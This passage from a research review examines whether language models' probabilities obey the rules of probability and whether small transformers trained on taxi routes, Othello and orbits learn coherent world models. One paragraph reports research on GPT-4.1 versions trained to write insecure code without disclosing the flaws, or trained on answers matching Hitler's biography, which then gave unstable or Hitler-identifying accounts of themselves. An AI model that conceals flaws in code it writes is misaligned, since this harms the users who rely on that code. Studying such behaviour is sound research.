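Probability theory sets exact rules for how the probabilities of related claims fit together. Testers can therefore check whether a model's probabilities are consistent without knowing the right answers, as in the earlier example about the number of stars in the Milky Way. In studies from 2026, models gave probabilities that nearly followed the rules when the prompt supplied every number, and one model did so when it received all the related questions at once. Mismatches were larger when models had to judge vague evidence and answer each question in a separate conversation.

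### Negation and implication

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used 160 classification problems, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In most of them, a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another ("entailment"), contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The researchers asked in separate queries whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two.

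The researchers tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning off. A model's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1. Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen's were off by 0.293 when the researchers took its probability for each statement to be the probability it assigned to "yes" as the first token of its answer. By this measure, Qwen answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs.

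When the researchers told Qwen to write down its probabilities, the average discrepancy fell to 0.122, and answering "yes" to both became more common than answering "no" to both. Much of the incoherence therefore came from how the researchers measured the probability. The written figures matter more to most users, who never see token probabilities.

Jev did worse with three alternatives than with two. Its separate probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, rather than 1. Both models also broke a rule of implication. A label that is "entailment" cannot be "neutral", so the probability of "entailment" should not exceed the probability of "not neutral". Jev exceeded the limit by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of such checks, and Qwen did so in 14.5%.

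A low failure rate on implication is weaker evidence of coherence than the same rate on negation. A model breaks the rule "if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal" only if it accepts "dog" and rejects "mammal". Random yes-or-no answers would satisfy this rule 75% of the time, but a negation test only 50%. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), which introduces a set of such tests, rates negation as more than twice as informative as implication.

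Li and colleagues did not test rewordings that keep the same logical form, so some of these mismatches may reflect sensitivity to wording. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and "Y or Z", which mean the same thing here, differed by 0.060 on average, which is about the size of its error on negation. Other models may do better. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found that GPT-5 obeyed the negation rule almost perfectly. It still made some errors with combined events, where people sometimes rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone.

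### Betting against a model's forecasts

Checking one rule at a time can miss mismatches that involve several answers. A more general test is to treat a model's probabilities as betting odds and look for a Dutch book, a set of bets at those odds that makes a profit whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 combinations of these ranges, each in a separate session. In one case, a model gave one range a probability of 0.4000, the next range 0.3833, and the two together 0.8167, although the separate probabilities add up to 0.7833. Someone who bet at these odds on each range and against the combination, with each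 winning bet returning a third of a dollar, would gain about 1.1 cents whatever the stock did.

The incoherence score is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. It also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent, provided each of them can move by that much. In the example, moving each of the three probabilities by about 0.011 would make them coherent.

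Average scores ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about 100 times as high. The models' accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, partly because squaring shrinks small errors. A forecast that is 0.1 away from the best possible one adds only 0.01 to the expected squared error. More coherent models tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, was the most coherent of the 15 models, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model ran with its provider's default reasoning setting, which may have affected the ranking.

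Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. The model's incoherence rose when the prompt included a note that the user had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. It rose most when the note expressed optimism or gave a gut feeling of 70%. A model could reasonably take a user's opinion into account, but its probabilities should still add up.

When the model received all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. It could therefore give coherent forecasts, but its forecasts were less coherent when it received the questions separately. Random variation explains little of the incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical across five runs. People who ask related questions in different conversations would get the less coherent answers.

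### The law of total probability

The stock questions ask about ranges that the tester has defined. In many real decisions, people have to estimate something they haven't been told, such as whether a source is reliable, before they can answer. Potash tested whether models' answers fit together in such cases, using the law of total probability:

P(X) = P(z) × P(X given z) + P(not z) × P(X given not z)

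Suppose a model puts the chance that a newspaper is careful at 70%. It puts the chance that a factory will close at 90% if the newspaper is careful and 30% if it isn't. The overall chance of closure must then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, or 72%. If the model answers 80% when asked directly, its answers do not fit together.

Potash measures the gap, or residual, in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds are 1.386 for 80% and 0.944 for 72%, so the residual is 0.442. On this scale, doubling a probability from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as raising it from a third to a half. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of roughly 2.5 percentage points.

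The models received each question in a separate call and could not see their other answers. There were four families of items:

- **Source** items contain reports from news sources with different track records. The hidden fact is whether one source is careful.
- **Diagnostic** items contain the inspection log of a faulty machine. The hidden fact is which of three faults it has.
- **Causal** items contain a table of counts, such as how batteries from two production lines performed after slow or fast charging. The question is what would happen if someone imposed one treatment on all of them.
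- **HoVer** items, named after the dataset they come from, split a claim into several parts and include reports on each part. Invented names keep models from answering from memory.

Source, diagnostic and HoVer items came in two versions. One gave all the numbers needed, and the other used words such as "usually".

A residual can come from a lasting mismatch or from answers that shift with the wording. To tell these apart, Potash asked each of 60 items in three wordings. If the residuals for one item were +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, they would average zero and look like noise. Residuals of +0.3, +0.4 and +0.5 would suggest a lasting mismatch. Potash squared each item's average residual and took the mean over items. Averaging three residuals leaves some noise, so it then subtracted a third of the variance between wordings. The square root of the result is the persistent residual.

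The table gives the results for the three families with a hidden fact. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval for the persistent residual excludes zero.

| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08* | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27* | 16,900 |
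| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28* | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35* | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same mean residual, but more of Gemini's seemed to persist across wordings. Averaging several answers would reduce noise but not remove persistent residuals. A fixed correction wouldn't help much either, because most of the persistent residuals varied in direction from item to item.

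Every model had a mean residual below 0.06 when the source and diagnostic items supplied all the numbers. The residuals were largest on the verbal HoVer items, at 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. These items combine vague evidence with a claim that is true only if all its parts are true.

DeepSeek's answers to one causal item clearly conflicted, even though the prompt contained the numbers it needed. It correctly worked out each production line's share of the batteries and how well slow-charged batteries from each line performed. Those answers imply that 60.5% of all batteries would do well if charged slowly. When asked for that figure directly, DeepSeek gave 67.35%, which is the success rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. That rate is higher because a larger share of those batteries came from the line that did better with slow charging.

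### Do mismatches reveal wrong answers?

Each of Potash's items has a known correct probability, so he could compare a model's residuals with its errors. Within each model, the rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error in the direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62.

Part of this relationship follows from arithmetic. If a model answers 80% directly but its other answers imply 72%, the errors of the two estimates must add up to at least 0.44 in log-odds. A large residual therefore guarantees a substantial error in at least one of the two estimates. If their errors were independent and normally distributed with the same spread, this alone would produce a rank correlation of nearly 0.4. Most of the observed correlations are higher, perhaps because difficult items cause both larger residuals and larger errors.

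A residual doesn't show which estimate is wrong. Among items with residuals above 0.5, the estimate built from components was closer to the truth for 64% of Gemini's items but 28% of Haiku's. A small residual doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Where residuals were at most 0.1, the models' direct answers still had average errors of 0.21 to 0.41. On the verbal items, some of that error comes from how a model translates "usually" into a number.

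The comparison of all seven models used only 95 items, and the estimates of persistent residuals came from 57 of them. GPT-6.1 Sol had only two residuals above 0.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had four, too few to show how reliably large residuals identify either model's errors.

### Can one belief explain many answers?

People's stated probabilities often break the rules of probability too, but we can still predict much of what they do from what they seem to believe. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, applied this looser standard to nine models. They gave each model 16 prompts about the same case, such as a patient who might have chronic kidney disease. Some prompts asked how likely the disease was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

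The researchers inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers and used that number to predict its other answers. They scored the predictions by how often these put two cases in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on medical cases, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a hidden enemy) and forecasts of social science experiments. Weaker models scored much lower.

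Weaker models also responded differently to equivalent descriptions of a decision. When the prompt described the action as a bet, they often acted only at a higher probability. GPT-5.6 Terra showed little of this effect.

These results are compatible with Potash's. A model can rank patients in the same order every time, which is enough for a high score here, and still give probabilities that do not add up. A user could more safely rely on such a model to decide which patients to test first than to supply probabilities that must be combined in a calculation.

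### Contradictions when the same question is repeated

A model can also give incompatible answers when asked the same question several times. Testing for this measures what this report calls sampling stability, but compares the meaning of the answers instead of their wording. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked each model each of 175 questions 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the 20 answers to each question into groups, so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from two different groups.

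They tried to exclude answers that varied only because a question was ambiguous or a model had no preference between the options. They therefore chose short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether someone who has had four beers can drive home. A model could also decline to answer, and counted as stable if it always did so.

The 16 ordinary models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranged from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, and most ran without reasoning. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Even at 71%, contradictory answers could be rare, because a question fails if just one of its 20 answers contradicts the others. If every answer had a 1.7% chance of departing from the model's usual position, about 71% of questions would pass.

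Graham and colleagues also tested versions of GPT-4.1 further trained on one narrow kind of example, which researchers use to study how harmful behavior develops. One version, trained to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked who it was. Another, trained on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who the model was.

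A summary score expresses the spread of a model's answers as an equivalent number of equally common positions. It averaged about 1.06 for the ordinary models and was about 2.4 for the model trained on insecure code. Some of this instability may reflect general damage, since that model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics had fallen from 94% to 78%. But other narrowly trained models were unstable without losing accuracy. For the models trained on politically slanted economics answers, adding an equal amount of ordinary data to the training mix restored stability.

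The test was designed to flag only obvious contradictions, and the judge's instructions said that finding none was common. Developers also train models to respond well to questions like the one about driving after drinking. The high scores therefore show that the ordinary models rarely reverse themselves on such questions, but the models may be less stable on harder or less familiar ones.

### Does longer reasoning make models more coherent?

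Reasoning helps when the task is a well-defined calculation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models follow Bayes' rule for revising a probability after new evidence. Models broke the rule when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning, recent models calculated exact probabilities when a formula was available, and stayed accurate over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could run code, they closely approximated answers that have no simple formula.

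Potash found no sign that additional reasoning helps models that already reason. The two most coherent models in the table used the fewest tokens. These models differ in many other ways, so he also compared the three wordings of each item within a single model. Answers to the wording that led to more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent. He did not compare a model's coherence at different reasoning effort settings, so the results do not show the effect of raising that setting.

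Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reported that models' failures become less coherent as they reason for longer. Their measure concerns repeated attempts at one task. They divide a model's error into bias, which is a consistent tendency toward a wrong answer, and variance, which is scatter between attempts:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model scores 0 if it always picks the same wrong option, and 1 if all its mistakes are on questions it usually answers correctly. The researchers wanted to know whether future systems are more likely to pursue a wrong goal steadily or to fail unpredictably.

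Hägele and colleagues' measure is very different from Potash's. Suppose a model always answers 80% when asked directly, and its component answers always imply 72%. Its answers don't vary, so Hägele and colleagues would count all of its error as bias, but Potash would record a persistent mismatch. Their measure scores each question separately against a correct answer, while his requires several related questions but no correct answer. Longer reasoning could affect one measure and not the other.

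Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more scattered on questions that drew longer reasoning, but those questions were also harder. To separate length from difficulty, they split the attempts at each science question into two halves by length of reasoning. Errors were more scattered in the longer half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

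Longer reasoning may not be the cause of this scatter, since a model may reason for longer on a particular attempt because it has become confused. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Claude Sonnet 4. In the earlier comparison of two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, reasoning made wrong answers agree more often, which also suggests that it does not increase scatter in general.

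Graham and colleagues object to the measure itself. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores 1.0, because its usual answer is correct and all of its small error counts as variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. The score can therefore rise as a model becomes more accurate, even if its answers change less often.

Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the data behind Hägele and colleagues' finding that larger models were sometimes less coherent on hard questions. On four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question differ, the largest model in each of three families was more stable than the smallest. This undermines the claim about size. It has less bearing on the comparison of shorter and longer attempts, which were similarly accurate. Graham and colleagues did not reanalyze those results.

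A model can also reason its way to different conclusions in separate conversations. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in these probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model's answers also generally predicted its other answers better when both followed the same piece of reasoning. A user who asks related questions after one analysis may therefore get answers that fit together, but get a different set of answers after another analysis of the same facts.

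## Models trained on maps, games and planets

Checking a few related answers can expose a contradiction, but it can't show whether all of a model's answers fit a single picture of the world. To test that, researchers train small models on worlds whose rules are completely known, such as a street map, a board game or the motion of planets. The aim is to see whether the model learns a world model, an internal picture of states and rules that would explain all of its answers. In the best-known experiment, models gave nearly perfect directions through Manhattan but failed tests of whether those directions fit one map. A later study found an accurate map inside one of these models and traced many of the model's mistakes to losing track of its position.

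### Why legal moves are not enough

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats each world as a deterministic finite automaton, a system with a finite number of states and a rule that gives the next state after every legal move. For a taxi, the state is its current intersection and its destination, and the moves are compass directions.

The simplest test is to check whether a model's next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues proved that if a model's possible next moves are exactly the legal ones after every possible sequence, the model has recovered the whole automaton. But a model that is nearly always right may still be far from recovering it.

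Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal unless its column is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, is sure to make a legal move in more than 99% of possible positions.

A better test comes from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s. It implies that two states count as different only if some continuation is valid from one and not the other. For example, two boards might be identical except that the first column has room for two more disks on one board and three on the other. The same next moves are legal on both, so a test that looks one move ahead can't tell them apart, but dropping three disks into the first column is legal only on the board with room for three.

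Vafa and colleagues based two measures on this idea. Sequence compression compares two routes that lead to the same state. Any continuation that is reasonably probable under the model after one route should also be reasonably probable after the other. Sequence distinction compares routes that lead to different states, where some continuations should be possible after only one route. Distinction recall is the share of these differences that the model reproduces. Distinction precision is the share of the differences in the model's continuations that are real. The random Connect-4 program has a recall of 0 because it treats every board the same way.

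### Directions through Manhattan

The main experiment used the start and end points of real taxi rides and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets connecting them. The researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, only on lists of directions. Each list gave an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as "N" or "SE". One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks to the destination.

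All three did very well by the usual standards. The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of the trips it had not seen. The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from a model's internal activity, to identify the taxi's current intersection.

| Training routes | Next move legal | Probe finds the position | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
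|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest in simulated traffic | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A model with a perfect map would score 1 on the last three measures. The first two models did badly on all three. The random-walk model could tell different states apart, but half the time it treated two routes to the same state differently.

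But the compression test is strict. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after the first route and checked whether the model gave every move in them a probability above 1% after the second. A single failure gave the pair a score of zero. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of failing, about half the pairs would fail. A legal move also counts as a failure if its probability is 1.1% after the first route and 0.9% after the second. The random-walk model's score of 0.50 could come from fairly rare errors. When the test looked only one move ahead, that model scored 100%.

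Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's routes for 6,400 random trips. Their method added a false street only when no true one would fit. The random-walk model's map still contained streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that would have to pass over other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. So the model's errors were not scattered at random, but this comparison can't show whether they came from a bad map or from certain difficult situations.

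The last test introduced detours. At each move, a randomly chosen legal move had some chance of replacing the model's own. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest in simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

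The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 moves. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about a third of routes that long would include at least one. About a third of the first model's routes failed, so a single detour apparently made most of the affected routes fail.

Detours hardly affected the random-walk model until they replaced most of its moves. Even when each detour was the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability, 93% of its routes were valid at a 50% chance of detours and 51% at a 75% chance. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, a news article about the study, therefore overstates the result when it reports that detours caused all the navigation models to fail.

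The random-walk model probably did better because its training data included many inefficient routes, while a dataset of only shortest routes has no examples of a taxi recovering from a wrong turn. It also had about 40 times as much training data as the shortest-route model. But the simulated-traffic model had 14 times as much data as the shortest-route model and did no better, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

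### An accurate map, used unreliably

A model can give a wrong direction because its map is wrong or because it has lost track of its position on an accurate map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internal activity to find out which was the case.

Each intersection had a distinct pattern of activity in the model. At the best of the model's 48 layers, or stages of calculation, these patterns identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Probes also predicted which intersection a legal move would lead to, with 89% accuracy.

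A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Beckmann and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity to see whether its moves would change. Partway through a trip, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's position with the pattern for another intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the model then chose the correct move from the new position. When they inserted the pattern for a random intersection instead, it chose that move only 8% of the time.

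The model also had a separate signal for the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this "goal compass", more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of long trips that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%. The model therefore used different mechanisms to follow the streets and to reach its destination.

Many of the errors came from overlap between the intersection patterns. The model packs more than 4,500 of these patterns into a small part of its internal activity. If the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may choose a move that is legal only there. Some of these mix-ups are harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns.

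Errors were most common when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was at least 20 moves from its destination. These situations made up only 0.1% of all situations in ordinary training rides. In the kind of trips used to draw the maps, they made up 5.4% of situations but accounted for 57% of the trips that left the street network.

The random-walk model often failed the compression test even though it correctly represented where the routes met. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the model's activity placed both routes at the correct intersection. When they moved the destinations farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the positions were still correct in 99.8% of cases. The model made its mistakes on the long continuations after the routes met.

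The model may fail for reasons other than losing track of its position. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout the tests, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of trips completed despite detours rose from 63% to 72%. Most of the shortfall on both measures remained, either because the failures had other causes or because the correction was too crude.

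The original conclusion is better supported for the models trained on shortest routes. By the same method, only 13% of intersections reached the 90% standard in the shortest-route model and 17% in the simulated-traffic model. The earlier probe had found the position more than 90% of the time in both, but that figure was an average over examples from rides, so busy intersections counted more.

Beckmann and colleagues argue that the random-walk model meets two conditions philosophers have proposed for representing the world: its internal structure matches the city's, and it uses that match to act. The nonexistent streets described earlier appear in a map drawn from the model's routes, not in the map found inside it. Like the anxious student, the model has more competence than its performance suggests. A passenger would still get lost, but a developer could try training the model on more long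 trips instead of reteaching it the streets.

### Reading an Othello board from a model's activity

The dispute about world models began with board games. In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an 8-by-8 board, and the legal moves depend on which tiles are already there. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes OthelloGPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on 20 million games in 2022. The training data were lists of moves such as "D3", with no rules or mention of a board. The model learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly, and probes could recover the state of the board from its activity. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that very simple probes were enough if the tiles were labeled as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white.

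Vafa and colleagues applied their measures to two of Li's models. One was trained on computer-generated games and scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. It also produced legal games at least 96% of the time when some of its moves were replaced with other legal ones. The other was trained on championship games and scored 0.00 on compression. When each of its moves had a 10% chance of being replaced with a random legal one, only 5% of its games were legal.

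These two models had performed similarly on older tests of legal moves and internal activity. Vafa told MIT that random play reveals "even the bad moves championship players wouldn't make". The result shows that a transformer can learn a nearly coherent world from lists of moves alone, if the lists are varied enough.

Later findings were less favorable. Two different Othello boards can allow the same legal next moves, so training a model to predict the next move is less likely to teach it to tell those boards apart. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found signs that models group such boards together. When they fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a new task) to output the whole board, its boards were often wrong but still had exactly the right set of legal moves.

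They also developed a test of inductive bias, the way a learner extends a few examples to new cases. They assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the model on 100 examples, and checked how it labeled other sequences of moves. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that relies on the board to make predictions should give the same label to different sequences that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards.

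The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. A network of the same design with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by these measures the training had not helped.

But Othello training helped with practical tasks based on the board. When the researchers fine-tuned both networks to identify which color had more tiles, the network with Othello training was right 96% of the time and the one without it 75%. So the Othello-trained network had learned something useful about the board that the inductive bias scores did not reflect. Models with better scores did tend to do better on such tasks, but Vafa and colleagues compared only a few designs.

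Tracking tiles that don't matter yet may also be useful to a model. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes part of OthelloGPT's representation of the board to "pre-caching", which means computing something early because it will help with later predictions. A tile that has no effect on this move may affect which moves are legal five turns later. This could explain why much of the board can be read from the model even though the model is less reliable about tiles with no immediate effect.

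Probes alone can't show how a model works, because several descriptions of a game may be readable from the same activity, and the model may use only one of them. Vafa and colleagues cite research from 2024 that found OthelloGPT's calculations resembled a "bag of heuristics", or many separate rules of thumb, more than a single model of the game. Some of the disagreement over whether OthelloGPT has a world model is about how unified its mechanisms must be to count as one.

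### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained these paths with laws that also applied to many other problems. By Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and the sun is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

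Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's laws. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions very accurately, even in systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it to predict forces. Given 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

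Next, they fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Across five samples, the software found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and not on distance. When the researchers instead used predictions from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the software recovered Newton's law every time.

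That comparison favors the simple method. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but the mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun, so a model given only positions can't work out the force. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. They included two true forces from every test system in the training data, which in principle is enough to infer the missing constant. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that mass no longer mattered. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better, so missing information alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

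The way the researchers presented the data may be a better explanation. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, a transformer has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) identifies this lack of "spatial smoothness" as one reason transformers fail to learn Newton's laws, and reports that a few simple changes to the design let them learn a Newtonian model.

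How much history a transformer could use also affected which model it learned. Calculating what happens next with Newton's laws requires only the current positions and velocities, while fitting an ellipse requires a longer stretch of the path. The 2025 result therefore shows that a model can predict accurately without having found the underlying law, but it doesn't show that transformers can't find it.

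### Can better training produce better maps?

Ordinary training does not directly reward a model for reaching the same internal state by different routes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds such a reward. During training, a small extra network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. This pushes the transformer to store everything it needs for later predictions in its current state, instead of looking back through the whole list of moves.

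They tested the method on the random-walk taxi data and compared it with ordinary training and two methods that predict several tokens ahead.

| Training method | Valid routes for new trips | Compression | Valid routes with a 75% chance of random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token (ordinary) | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several tokens, predicted separately | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several tokens, predicted jointly | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
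| Next internal state | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

Predicting the next internal state gave the best results, but the gain in compression over ordinary training was small. Ordinary training did better than in 2024, when the random-walk model scored 0.50 on compression and 74% with the same rate of detours. Teoh and colleagues trained on the data six times instead of once because they found one pass was not enough. Some of the incoherence in the original experiment may therefore have come from stopping training too early, although other differences between the models could have contributed.

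The table also shows that compression doesn't reliably predict how well a model handles detours. The model with a compression score of 0.32 handled them slightly better than the one that scored 0.65. This fits the finding by Beckmann and colleagues that a low score can reflect mistakes on long trips instead of a faulty map. In their smaller taxi models, replacing ordinary training with next-state training raised compression only from 0.52 to 0.56, but improved probes for street connections from 82% to 95%.

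Training a model to predict several tokens ahead can strengthen links that its training data does not contain. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a tiny model that saw only two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Training it to predict two steps ahead also strengthened a link from A to D, which neither route contained. Because C and D both lead to E, the training had partly merged them. To discourage such shortcuts, the researchers made each long-range prediction match the internal state that the model reaches when it follows the true route.

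On the shortest-route taxi data, their best version raised compression from 0.108 to 0.143. With a 1% chance of detours, the share of valid routes rose from 69% to 73%. Both gains are about twice their standard error, so they could be partly due to chance. Distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285, a larger change. The model became slightly better at recognizing when two states were the same but worse at recognizing when they differed.

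The choice of training routes mattered much more than either method. Even with the improved training, the shortest-route model's compression was far below the 0.50 that a model trained on random walks reached with ordinary training in 2024. Beckmann and colleagues also concluded that data mattered most.

### From small models to large ones

Only one of the 2024 experiments tested general language models. Vafa and colleagues gave them puzzles about three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" and "Bob is in seat 2 and Cara is in seat 3" describe the same arrangement, so any further statement consistent with one should be consistent with the other. The models could write out their reasoning before answering.

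| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 88% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 88% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 85% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 77% | 0.08 | 0.42 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But in 79% of the compression tests, it accepted a further statement after one description and rejected it after an equivalent one. Each test used up to five further statements, and one mismatch was enough to fail. If mismatches were independent, GPT-4 would have had to judge about 27% of the statements differently to get this score. That is a high rate for a puzzle with only six possible arrangements. (The paper's text gives 40% as the upper limit for compression,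 but its table includes the score of 0.53 for Qwen.)

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current reasoning models could list the six arrangements. But larger problems may still be hard for them, since GPT-5.4 did much worse on a line of 2,048 people when some statements were reversed.

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the orbit test to three reasoning models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each prompt, they listed 450 positions of a planet around a sun, gave the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. Most predictions were poor. But the researchers did not tell the models that the values were forces, and the models had to write out a number for every position. The test covered only five solar systems, so it is weak evidence about whether these models could use Newton's law when they knew it applied.

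Researchers can use small models to test, under controlled conditions, whether a training method produces a coherent world model. They can compare the model's answers with the complete rules, change the training data, and alter the model's internal activity to find the cause of an error. They have learned this way that a model can produce nearly perfect next moves even when its map is poor, and that bad directions don't always result from a bad map.

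These studies can't show how often large models have these problems. A model trained only on taxi directions has no other source of information about Manhattan, while a general model has been trained on descriptions of the city and may be able to consult a map. Developers also train general models to reason and to give useful answers, which the taxi models never learned to do. Most subjects are also not finite automata. Medicine and law, for example, have no complete list of states or allowed moves to check answers against.

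Improvements may not carry over either. When Teoh and colleagues used next-state training on a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, its average accuracy on language benchmarks rose only from 58.8% to 59.2%. Zhong and colleagues tested their method only on route-finding and left open whether it would help with ordinary language.

The orbit experiments also leave out an advantage of general models, whose training text states Newton's law many times. The small transformer had to discover the law from the positions of planets. If a general model gives the wrong force, it may be failing to apply a fact it has already stored.

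## Whether a stored fact can be used in new ways

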